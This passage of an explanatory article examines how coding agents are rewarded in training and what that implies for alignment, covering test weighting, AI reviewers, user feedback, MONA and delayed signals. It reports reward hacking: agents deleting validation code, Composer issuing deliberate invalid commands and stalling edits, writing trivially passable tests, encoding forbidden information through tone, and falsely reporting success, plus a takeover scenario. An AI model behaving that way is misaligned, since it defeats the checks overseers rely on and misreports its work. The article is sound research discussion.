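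The speed of a rewrite also doesn't show how easy the new code will be to maintain. Sumner knew the old version of Bun well, and may know the new one less well after supervising its creation for only 11 days. It would be most informative to compare how many bugs users report in each version over its first year or two of use, and how long the engineers take to fix each one.

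## Whether other rewards close the gap

Companies train coding agents mainly on tests, and much of the code that passes those tests falls short in other ways, but training on tests isn't necessarily the cause. Models learn from a vast amount of public code, some of it bad, before they are rewarded for passing tests. Their prompts often ask only for a working program, and they may have little information about what the maintainers prefer. Prompts clearly affect code quality, since a prompt listing bad habits to avoid more than halved GPT 5.5's erosion in SlopCodeBench.

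### Whether training on tests makes code worse

Researchers could find out how the reward affects code quality by measuring the quality of one model's code before and after training it to pass tests, or by training copies of the same model on different rewards and comparing their code.

Cognition's results for SWE-2 provide a rough before-and-after comparison. Training raised Kimi K3's score on FrontierCode 1.1, which uses maintainers' written rules, from 44.2% to 50.0%. But Cognition notes that Kimi K3 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding, and the verifiers for SWE-2 may check more than tests. Patches that don't work also score zero on FrontierCode, so the whole gain could come from the model producing working patches more often.

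*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares a model's attempts at the same tasks before and after training. The untrained model tested its work narrowly, while the trained one first identified what its edits must not break. However, the researchers focused on tasks that only the trained model had solved, so they were bound to find improvements.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) reports the clearest case of harm. When the researchers extended training to 3,000 steps, the agent's success rate on pull requests rose to 65% because the agent had learned to remove validation code, which raised its reward. This one run shows that a reward can produce bad code, but not how often that happens.

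*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) trained copies of one model on several rewards. A reward for correctness alone raised the share of issues solved on the first try from 35.2% to 39.6%, but raised the precision of the agent's verification only from 26.8% to 28.5%. A reward that also gave credit for verification raised the share solved to 43.0% and the precision to 41.7%.

Neglect may be the more common problem, but there is little evidence. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found none that measured how exploiting tests during training affects code quality. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training a model on tests alone and having maintainers compare the working patches it wrote before and after that training.

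### Weighting the tests

The simplest change to the reward is to use stronger tests, but the result still comes at the end of the attempt. CodeLift, the method by Xu and colleagues, makes better use of a task's existing tests by changing how much each one counts.

It first runs every test on every patch in a group of attempts. Tests that give the same results on all the patches form one test group, and patches with the same results form one patch group. Each test group then gets a weight:

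weight = share of patch groups that fail it ÷ sum of these shares over all test groups

If four attempts at the leap-day bug are graded by eight old tests, a test for the reported crash in 2024, and a test for 2028, the old tests, which all four attempts pass, get a weight of 0. The 2024 test gets 1/3 and the 2028 test gets 2/3.

| Attempt | Old tests | 2024 test | 2028 test | Plain pass rate | CodeLift score |
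|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | pass | pass | pass | 1.0 | 1 |
| Hard-coded date | pass | pass | fail | 0.9 | 1/3 |
| Two attempts that still crash | pass | fail | fail | 0.8 | 0 |

The plain pass rate hardly separates the attempts. CodeLift does separate them, but it gives the patch that hard-codes the date a score of 1/3, which equals the average of the other three. Training therefore pushes the model neither towards that patch nor away from it, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would have pushed the model away from it.

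CodeLift also scores unfinished work. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the training program saves the code and later runs the hidden tests on it. If the agent wrote a good version and then broke it, the steps that led to the good version still get credit. This meant testing an average of 2.35 extra versions per attempt.

These changes make training more efficient. On average, the model could learn from 75.1% of the groups of attempts, compared with 47.9% under the all-or-nothing reward. On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the trained model solved 20.2% on the first try instead of 16.5%. A second model that was already much better at coding gained only 1 to 1.7 points on the same tasks.

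None of this measures quality beyond the tests, and agents can still game the tests in the usual ways. Xu and colleagues blocked the internet and deleted the repository's history so that agents couldn't look up the fix, but a patch that special-cases an input is still rewarded for any tests it passes.

### Using a reviewer's ranking

A reviewer can distinguish between patches that all pass the tests. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaomi added an AI reviewer to the training of its MiMo models. The tests still decide which attempts pass. The reviewer then inspects all the attempts at a task together, runs its own checks where needed, and ranks the ones that passed.

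It scores each patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 30% |
| Precise implementation | 25% |
| No unnecessary changes | 20% |
| No unintended side effects | 15% |
| Consistency with the existing code | 10% |

From the scores and ranking, each passing patch gets a factor between 0.2 and 1. The training program uses it to divide the credit:

advantage = (1 − pass rate of the group) × patch's factor ÷ average factor of the passing patches

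In the leap-day example with only the 2024 test, two of four attempts pass, the clean fix and the hard-coded date, and each has an advantage of 0.5. Suppose the clean fix gets a factor of 1. The hard-coded date gets 0.2, because the rules put workarounds aimed at a test in the lowest tier. The average factor is 0.6, so the advantages become 0.83 and 0.17. A cap that Xiaomi used in its main experiment would make them about 0.78 and 0.18. Training now heavily favours the clean fix, but it still pushes the model slightly towards hard-coding the date.

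The total credit for passing stays the same. When the researchers reduced the credit for worse patches without giving the difference to better ones, attempts grew much longer and the pass rate became unstable.

Dong and colleagues' main experiment comes closest to a direct test of two rewards. They trained the same starting model with tests alone and with tests plus the ranking. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, then compared attempts at 30 tasks without being shown which run each came from. Average quality was 3.70 out of 5 for tests alone and 4.03 with the ranking. Among attempts that passed, those trained with the ranking won 69.8% of comparisons on average.

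The ranking probably did improve the code, but several things make the size of the improvement uncertain:

- Claude Opus 5 used the same five criteria as the reviewer in training, so the result shows that the model learned those criteria. No maintainer read the patches.
- The final comparison came at step 28, when the run with tests alone was already failing. Its pass rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks, had fallen from 58.5% to 50.2% in eight steps, while the other run had reached 62.2%.
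- The average quality scores include failed attempts, so they partly reflect the difference in pass rates.

The experiment also had no run with random rankings. Such a run would show whether the reviewer's judgment helped or any uneven division of credit would have done the same. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* includes a similar check. When the researchers shuffled the extra credit, the success rate fell from 43.0% to 40.0%, which is about the rate with the correctness reward alone.

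### How reliable AI reviewers are

An AI reviewer can be wrong, and training will then reward its mistakes. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a model to judge from the record of an attempt whether the patch would pass its tests. It was right 78% of the time on one set of attempts and 62% on another, where always giving the more common answer would have been right 68% of the time. Predicting test results isn't the same as judging quality, but it has a known answer, which judging readability does not.

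Rubrics make the reviewer's task more specific. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has an agent write a weighted rubric for each issue, with items such as which functions should change and whether the coding agent stays within a reasonable number of steps. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) uses agent-written rubrics to choose among finished patches and leaves their use in training to future work. Most of its rubric items were useful, but some required too much detail or repeated each other. If used in a reward, an item that requires one particular design would cause the same problem as a test that requires a function called `get_annotation`.

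Many rubrics don't concern the finished code. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an AI reviewer pick the best of several possible next steps during an attempt, then trained a model on the resulting attempts that passed their tests. The reviewer's four criteria were following a set workflow, gaining information, planning, and avoiding errors. The model solved more test tasks than one trained on attempts selected by tests alone. It also wasted fewer steps, which saves money but doesn't make the code easier to change.

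### Using automatic quality scores

Static analysis tools, which check code for problems without running it, cost less to run than AI reviewers and give the same result every time for the same code. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes such a tool in a five-part reward, alongside test results and similarity to a known solution.

Useless code can easily score well on tools that measure code quality. Kadam describes a study in which a model rewarded only for quality learned to submit empty code or comments, which gave the tools nothing to mark down. The methods that avoided this combined the quality score with a reward for correctness. Masud and colleagues likewise recommend adding scores for secondary goals only once the tests pass.

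A model trained on a combined reward can still learn to reduce the tools' warnings without improving the code in other ways. Kadam trained two Gemma models with such a reward and compared them with the untrained versions. Each model, trained or untrained, wrote four solutions, and a program chose the best, partly by the tools' findings. The trained models' code had 6.3 and 6.7 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines. But it was no less complex by a measure outside the reward, and human raters scored it only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.26.

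Most studies would miss this because they measure the same thing they reward. Of the 124 studies of training methods in Kadam's review, only 15 measured any kind of quality they weren't trying to improve.

### Learning from users

People who use an agent notice things its tests don't measure. They know what they wanted, and they often undo a bad edit within minutes.

Cursor has used such reactions to train two products. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so even a small preference shows up quickly in the data.

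Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does larger pieces of work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, and checks it on benchmarks before release. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users:

| Measure | Change |
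|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The changes are in the right direction, but the first two are small. Faster responses may also explain some of the drop in complaints. Jackson and colleagues don't specify how long an edit must stay in the code to count. Since they usually get feedback within an hour, the measure is probably a poor indicator of whether an edit is still there months later.

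Composer also found ways to game this reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less and changed the reward.

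Real users make some cheating harder to sustain because they complain when they don't get what they asked for, but only about what they notice. A user who never reads the code won't object to a rule pasted into twelve places, and the person who later has to change all twelve may be someone else.

### Episodes that include later changes

Training could also make an agent deal with the consequences of its own shortcuts. Each episode would contain a series of changes to one program, with later changes depending on earlier ones, and the reward would depend on the combined results of all the changes and the total resources they used.

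The episode has to be long enough for a shortcut's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits. In the online shop example, pasting the discount rule creates more work than it saves only after the sixth later change, so the agent would still benefit from the shortcut in an episode with three later changes.

Benchmarks such as SlopCodeBench and SWE-Maintain already have suitable sequences of tasks, but no one seems to have published a training run that uses such a reward.

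The signal might also be weak. In SWE-Maintain, agents building on their own test-passing code did about as well on the next change as agents building on human code. If awkward code lowered success on the next change from 50% to 47%, it would take about 2,200 attempts on each version of the code for the difference to be twice its standard error, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Longer sequences might produce larger differences, but each attempt would take more compute.

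Such episodes also create new ways to cheat. If the agent's early work affects how its later work is graded, the agent can use the early steps to make the later ones easier. For example, it might write weak tests in the first change and then easily pass them in the next ten.

### Signals after merging

Reverts, bug reports and outages come from real use, so no one has to predict what later work will look like. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) describe such signals as the closest to the truth, but also slow and hard to trace to one cause.

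Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, gives an idea of what a reward based on reverts would have to work with. The study followed pull requests merged in popular GitHub projects for 90 days:

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
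| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Even these figures are uncertain. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for mentions of reverts. Some of those reverts may have undone someone else's change to the file, and the method misses bad code that people rewrote without mentioning a revert. The agents also did different kinds of work for different users.

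Rewarding agents for code that survives has similar problems. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) points out that studies have to choose how long to follow the code, among other things, and that their results may disagree because of these choices rather than because of the agents. A company that rewarded survival would have to make the same choices, and its agent would learn to score well under them, perhaps by writing code that people are afraid to change.

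Late signals have three further difficulties, which add to each other.

There are few merged changes to learn from. If a habit raises the chance of a revert from 6% to 7%, a company would need about 4,900 merged changes with the habit and 4,900 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Only Codex has that many in Kraishan's data. A test suite, by contrast, gives a result for every attempt, including those that nobody would merge.

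**These rewards arrive late.** If Cursor released a new version of Composer every five hours, a reward measured 90 days after a change was merged would arrive 432 versions later and apply to choices that the current model may no longer make. Jackson and colleagues try to train on data from the current version because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far.

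**It is hard to tell which of an agent's choices caused a later problem.** Suppose an agent makes thirty changes to the online shop over three months. In change 4, it pastes the discount rule into several places. The tests pass each time, and the maintainers merge every change. Then change 30 alters the discount but misses one of the copies. Customers see one price in the basket and another at the checkout, so the maintainers revert change 30.

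Say the revert is worth a reward of −1. The training program could assign it in several ways:

| Rule | Change 4 | Change 29 | Change 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the change that was reverted | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Divide the blame equally | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Reduce the blame by 10% for each step back | −0.06 | −0.90 | −1 |

Change 30 is partly to blame, since a careful agent would have searched for every copy. But the first rule does not penalize change 4 at all. The second discourages 28 harmless changes as much as the two that caused the problem. The third, a common approach in reinforcement learning, penalizes change 29 fourteen times as much as change 4, even though change 29 had nothing to do with the problem.

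With enough data, the errors would average out, because changes like change 29 would be harmless in most sequences, while pasted rules would keep turning up before reverts. But that would take many more reverts, which are already rare. The alternative is to replay changes 5 to 30 with a shared function in place of the copies and see whether the revert still happens. Agents' results vary, so someone would have to do this several times for every early choice that might have mattered. Change 4 is also an episode of perhaps a hundred steps, only a few of which led to the decision to paste.

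Late signals may be more useful for checking other rewards than for training agents directly. Gorinova and colleagues suggest using them to decide which faster signals to trust. If the patches an AI reviewer ranks highly are reverted less often, the company has a reason to keep using that reviewer. This needs far less data than training an agent on reverts alone, because a reviewer has only a few criteria to check.

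### Rewarding a forecast

If waiting for the consequences is impractical, an overseer can predict them. The overseer estimates how useful each step will be later and gives the reward as soon as the agent takes the step. In the shop example, a reviewer who expected the copies to cause trouble would mark down change 4 on the day it was made, without waiting for a revert.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind as a way to prevent a kind of reward hacking that takes several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for rewards that come later. In MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, each step earns only

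reward = immediate result + overseer's forecast of its later usefulness

and later rewards don't count towards it. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

In one of their experiments, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to solve it. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed.

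This set-up invites cheating. Suppose the problem is to detect prime numbers. The agent could write ten tests that use only numbers such as 4, 6 and 8, for which the right answer is always "no". Every test is correct, and this program passes them all:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return False
```

With invented scores, the two ways of writing tests compare like this:

| Tests | Score for tests | Score for code | Credit for the tests in ordinary training | Credit for the tests in MONA |
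|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| All with the answer "no" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to prefer the useless tests because they make the second step easier, and MONA removes that incentive.

This happened in the experiment, which Farquhar and colleagues repeated ten times with each method. Agents with ordinary training earned high rewards, but their code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Agents trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code. The methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the second. The experiment was artificial in one respect, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn.

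An agent trained with MONA can still cheat within a single step, for example by special-casing the test inputs. It also won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

Their results also raise a problem for basing the forecast on what actually happens. In another experiment, an agent summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a later step decided on the loan from the summary. When the summary's reward came from running that later step and scoring its decision, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, so the forecast itself became something the agent could manipulate. A company that checked its reviewers against the histories of old projects would probably run less of this risk than one that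 rewarded each change by that change's results.

An agent can learn from imperfect forecasts. In a simple grid game, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's estimates, and the agent could still learn the intended behaviour if it could look a few steps ahead. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the basic result in that game and began testing overseers that learn their judgments from data. But random errors are easier to cope with than consistent ones. If reviewers always dislike long functions, training will teach the agent to avoid them even when they cause no trouble.

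Some forecasts cover too short a period. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) predicts an attempt's final reward while the agent is still working. This can save time, but if the final reward comes from tests, even an accurate prediction will miss everything the tests miss. Predictions of maintenance costs are harder to check, and simple ones based on erosion and similar measures have done badly so far. Experienced maintainers may well do better, but nobody has measured how accurate their forecasts are.

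### What companies disclosed in 2026

Xiaomi describes its reviewer in the most detail, listing the criteria, their weights and the credit for each rank. The company used the method to train MiMo-V2.6-Flash and the larger MiMo-V2.6-Pro on a mixture of coding and other tasks. It compared the final models only with other companies' models, so the reviewer's effect on them is unknown.

Cognition has published the form of SWE-2's reward, but not what its verifiers check.

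*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) includes a table of rewards for that coding model. The task's unit tests come first, and the model gets partial credit for progress that doesn't break anything. Penalties cover repetitive or garbled output, and a separate list of faults includes failing to run relevant tests after a fix. Most of these items concern how the model behaves while it works.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) partly credits "behavioral" rewards for the model's improvement. Cursor has described two ways Composer gamed its live reward, but it has not disclosed the full formula or how much weight it gives to edits that last. The report lists making better use of longer-term training signals as future work.

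## What coding shows about feedback given before the consequences

Tests, reviewers and forecasts all grade an agent's work before anyone knows how it will turn out. Much of the effort to align AI systems, or make them do what people want, works this way too. People or other models rate what a system has done, and training pushes it towards whatever they rated well. One reason to expect this to keep working as AI improves is that judging work seems easier than producing it. Coding is a useful place to check this, because agents already do a lot of it and some of the consequences are now visible.

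### The claim that judging is easier than producing

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) gave five reasons for optimism about the alignment work at OpenAI, where Leike then worked. One was that judging work is easier than doing it. For example, football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. Leike planned to have AI systems do alignment research while people, with help from AI assistants, checked the results. In one experiment, critiques written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws.

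Leike also cites peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, yet review committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). Two committees can also agree on a paper and both be wrong about whether it will prove useful.

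Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that an AI system's ability to judge outcomes should extend to new situations more easily than its ability to bring them about. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output, is often a small addition to a much larger model. A judge who is unsure can also assume the worst. But Millidge warns that a powerful model trained hard against a much weaker reward model may find outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

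Wei (2025) notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the code behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking whether the site works is quick. Whether it works is the easiest part of its quality to see, though. Finding out whether engineers can still add features to it three years later means waiting about that long.

### Problems that the judge doesn't see

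Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) discusses cases where they can't see what goes wrong. Suppose a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The easiest way is to stop the program from reporting errors. Customers then have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer hears about it. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, a coding agent later did something similar when it learned to remove validation code because that raised its reward.

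Some problems also appear too slowly for a test to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have had to run for decades, at large scale, to reveal the harm. In other cases the judge doesn't know what to ask. Wentworth points out that people who know little about software engineering can't tell good engineers from bad ones, because it matters not only whether the code works.

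Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, imagines a model trained on many kinds of task to earn as much reward as possible by the end of each episode. Its software is graded on speed, style, and the bugs that tools or reviewers catch. When evaluators underrate a harm, the model can earn more reward by causing it. One example is the quick fix, which people find appealing even when the problems it causes later outweigh the benefit.

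Hiring better evaluators would help, but a company is limited to the people available. In the *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra imagines the medieval Catholic Church training an AI system with its brightest scholars as judges. The system would still get more reward for telling them what they already believed.

Cotra concludes that such training would probably lead to an AI takeover if developers raced ahead with only basic precautions. The coding evidence mainly concerns gaps in the grading, but her conclusion depends on much more than those gaps, including models that understand their own training and plan around it.

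### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) answers Wentworth that many fields have problems like these and still make progress. Its author imagines a very careful team starting with a roughly human-level AI system that mostly accepts correction, and gives them about an 11% chance of making it do so reliably. A critic replies in the comments that these fields mostly progress when they have some way around the problems, such as customers who can recognise a bad product. Software partly has this protection, since the next programmer to work on a bad patch often recognises it as bad, but the usual training reward doesn't include that programmer's opinion.

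Leike, now at Anthropic, had become more optimistic by January 2026. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that models became much better aligned during 2025, and that simple changes to training were often enough. The main evidence is an automated audit, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the transcript. This judgement is also made before any consequences. Leike also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are hard to evaluate reliably. One commenter objects that fuzzy judgements, including decisions about how to structure code, occur throughout every long piece of work, so nobody can check them all separately.

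The Qwen Team (2026), which trains Alibaba's Qwen models, disputes the original claim in *The Verification Horizon*. It argues that for coding agents, producing a plausible solution has become easier than reliably checking it. A good check has to be practical to run at the scale of training, close to what the user wants, and hard to game. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover only a little of what users want. AI reviewers cover more but are easier to fool. Expert reviewers cover what users want well and are hard to fool, but there are too few of them.

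Even so, a better judge improved the team's results. The team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agent for shortcuts during training. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved through shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team expects to have to keep improving its checks as the models improve.

### An argument from coding

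The coding evidence suggests an argument against relying on early feedback:

1. Developers optimise agents against a judgement made when the task ends.
2. That judgement misses things that matter.
3. The best judge available at the time would still miss them.
4. What holds for code also holds where outcomes are slower or harder to undo.

If all of this is true, early feedback alone can't keep capable AI systems aligned. But Leike's claim still holds if a better judge would catch what the current ones miss, because the problem could then be fixed by using that judge.

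### What training actually optimises

The reinforcement learning that companies have described mostly fits the first premise. Even Xiaomi's AI reviewer reads the patches after the attempts are over. Longer tasks don't necessarily change this. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) point out in *Multi-step SWE* that some benchmarks set tasks of up to 20 hours but grade them only once, at the end.

But before agents are trained with that reward, they learn from public code and discussions, in which programmers have complained for decades about duplicated rules and tangled functions. Agents probably learn something about problems that appear later this way. Developers also change the reward when they notice a bad result, as Cursor did when Composer started avoiding risky edits. That works only for problems that somebody notices and traces back to training.

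Tests, the usual way to judge a patch, almost certainly miss things that matter. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. One reason, according to the Qwen Team, is that the real purpose of a change may depend on offline discussions or a project's habits, which the written task leaves out.

The team built an AI judge to find tasks with this sort of defect and compared its answers with people's. On a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the judge scored about 91 out of 100 for deciding whether the instruction was clear. It scored only 81 for deciding whether the tests matched the instruction, because it had to work out from the source code what the tests covered.

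### What the best reviewer would still miss

Much of the coding evidence counts against the third premise. Maintainers saw faults that the tests had missed, and researchers exposed many others by writing more tests. In SWE-Maintain, code that passed its tests caused little or no measurable difficulty in the next one or two changes, and some of the drop in CodeThread came from faults that one more test would have caught. A better way to judge the code was available for most of these failures, but the training or benchmark didn't use it.

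That supports Leike and Millidge, but judging can be easier than producing and still take too much human time. A person can usually review a patch faster than they could write it, but not nearly as fast as an agent can write one. In the NVIDIA configuration described earlier, each training step produces 512 attempts. A maintainer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 85 hours for a single step. Using an AI reviewer would save human time, but the agent may then learn to exploit the reviewer's weak points, as Millidge warns.

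Even a good reviewer would miss some problems, however thorough the review, because they depend on code that has not been written yet. In SWE-Maintain's scheduling library, the agent's switch from `xrange` to `range` caused trouble only because the developers later added code that used the old name. A reviewer might well have preferred the agent's version, since `range` is the Python 3 name.

This is a delayed harm, but a mild one. The program crashed as soon as the new code ran, which made the problem obvious in a way that the harm from leaded petrol was not, and one added line would fix it.

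A reviewer also doesn't have to predict each case correctly. In the online shop example, pasting the discount rule saves 60 minutes at first and adds 10 minutes to every later change. Suppose half of all shops make 4 more changes and the other half make 20, so the average is 12. Then

average net cost of pasting = 12 × 10 − 60 = 60 minutes

A reviewer who knows only the average should mark down the pasted rule every time. This will be wrong for the half of shops where pasting saved 20 minutes overall, but it will still teach the agent the better habit. If reviewers wrongly believe that the average is 5 changes, they will calculate that pasting saves 10 minutes (5 × 10 − 60 = −10) and reward it, so more training will strengthen the bad habit.

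The third premise therefore requires good reviewers to misjudge how much work code will cause later, and to do so in a consistent direction, not just to be uncertain about it. Cotra suggests people do this with quick fixes, but nobody has measured whether experienced maintainers do it with code. They might even overestimate the later work and insist on tidiness that never saves anyone time. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many working patches for poor quality, while SWE-Maintain found little extra difficulty in building on working code. However, the two studies used different patches, and SWE-Maintain followed each one for only two further changes.

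Millidge's advice to assume the worst when unsure doesn't solve this. It helps only when the reviewer has doubts, and few reviewers would have doubted `range`. Following it also means rejecting good work, as METR's maintainers did with nearly a third of the human patches.

### A reviewer with unlimited time

A tireless reviewer with unlimited time before the next change arrives could read every line, try thousands of inputs and attack the program in every way they could think of. They could also invent twenty plausible future changes and make each one twice, once on the code with the pasted rule and once on a version with a shared function. That would replace much of the forecast with measurement. This reviewer could find most of the faults reported in the studies of agents' patches.

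The invented changes might not resemble the real ones. The shop's owner also might not know what they want until they have used the program. The Qwen Team notes that people often can't state everything they expect until a failure exposes an omission. More time also doesn't correct a mistake that every reviewer shares. Cotra's medieval scholars could have deliberated for another century and still made the same mistake. In software, the shared mistake might be failing to defend against a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

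Human programmers face the same limits. Someone who wrote `xrange` in the 1990s could hardly have known that Python 3 would drop the name, and it would be odd to blame them. It is fairer to judge an agent by how well it used what could be known at the time. A patient reviewer could mostly judge that, but no company could afford such a review for every training attempt.

### Code that nobody changes again

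Suppose someone asks for a script to draw one chart and deletes the script afterwards. Pasting the same rule into three places in the script causes no problems later. A reviewer would be wrong to object to it, although the same objection would be right for the online shop. The chart still has to be correct, but a better check could have found a mistake in it that day, so the third premise has very little force here.

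The person who sets the task often has a rough idea of how long people will use the code, so sharing that estimate with both the agent and the reviewer would be an easy improvement. The estimate won't always be right, because scripts meant for one afternoon sometimes run for years.

Unchanged code can also cause trouble later if its surroundings change. A program that loads every order into memory may work for a small shop but crash once the shop has a million orders. Code can also do harm that remains after it is deleted, as when a company closes a branch because a script produced a wrong chart.

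### An agent that can rewrite everything

Messy code would matter less if an agent could quickly replace it whenever someone needed a change. In the shop, suppose an agent can replace the pasted copies with a shared function just before the first later change, and that rewriting and checking the code takes 50 minutes. The copies then add at most 50 minutes of later work, less than the 60 that pasting saved, so the shortcut was worth taking. If rewriting and checking take 90 minutes, the shortcut again adds more work than it saves. The agent may need only a few minutes to rewrite the code, so whether the shortcut is worth taking depends mainly on how long the checking takes.

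*Multi-step SWE* gives some idea of how far agents are from this. Its 69 tasks each have 5 to 15 steps, and agents must build each step on the code they wrote for earlier steps. One task moves a web application through successive versions of the Rails framework, from 4.0 to 8.1. Another takes an interpreter for the Lua language from version 5.1 to 5.5. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the tasks were not completed by any model.

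The standard is strict, because a single failed step fails the whole attempt. The tasks average 8.3 steps, so a model with an independent 82% chance of passing each step would complete about 19% of its attempts. The failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations, which is a more serious problem for cheap rewriting. Zeng and colleagues could catch this in the migration tasks because they had recorded the original program's behavior and replayed those recordings on the new one. A company without such recordings would have to make them first.

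The benchmark doesn't compare rewriting a program with extending it, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a good judge is more valuable when code is easy to produce. Rewriting also fixes only the code, and doesn't refund customers who paid the wrong price or make a leaked password secret again.

### Where outcomes are slower or harder to undo

Code is unusually easy to judge because people can run it, compare two versions and usually undo a bad change. If early feedback has problems even with code, it might seem bound to do worse in medicine or public policy.

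Leike's essay includes a case of this kind, taken from other researchers, in which an AI system designs a drug but can't explain how it works. People can't tell whether the drug is safe without human trials, and the trials miss side effects that develop very slowly. Leike accepts that AI-assisted judging wouldn't work well in this case unless there were enough safety margin to learn from real outcomes.

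But the coding results don't show how large the problem would be in such fields. The big, well-measured failures in coding come from weak checks, usually a handful of tests, and medicine already uses much stronger ones. Harm that even the best reviewer misses would carry over most directly, but the coding studies have found very little of it. The reasons to worry about slow harms therefore come more from examples like leaded petrol than from anything measured in software.

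Research is a closer comparison, and it matters more to Leike's plan. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, concludes that the bottleneck is often checking what agents did rather than their ability. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

Leike's 2022 essay says that an AI that does alignment research wouldn't need training on long-term outcomes. But its work would have long-term effects because developers would use it to build the next generation of models, so Leike wants that work checked more strictly than other work. If people accepted a flawed method, it could affect the models that help them check the next method. Similarly, an agent in SWE-Maintain copied its own faulty line-splitting into the next task.

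The usual reply is that developers can learn from each generation before they build the next. A commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse*, a January 2025 review of this debate, argues this but warns that it could fail if AI systems began improving themselves without people involved. Cognition learned this way in coding when it used earlier versions of SWE-2 to harden the checks for later ones. The method depends on problems appearing while they are still easy to fix. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) presents its author's intuition that models have become better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes.

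### Missing skill, missing information or misdirected aims

Poor code isn't necessarily a sign of poor alignment. An agent may be unable to write anything better, or it may not know what the maintainers want. But training may also have taught it to pursue the grade at the expense of what the user asked for. In that case its aim is misdirected, where "aim" means what its behaviour reliably works towards, whether or not the agent wants anything.

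Experiments can partly separate these explanations. Researchers can test whether missing information causes the violations by supplying it. When Li told GPT-5.5 about the reviewers' conditions, the agent broke them about a third less often. The remaining violations must have another cause, because the agent had been told about the conditions.

One way to test whether a model lacks a skill is to ask it for better work. In SlopCodeBench, GPT 5.5 could write code with much lower erosion when the prompt warned it against bad habits. It also passed fewer checkpoints, which may mean that it couldn't keep erosion low and pass as many checkpoints at the same time.

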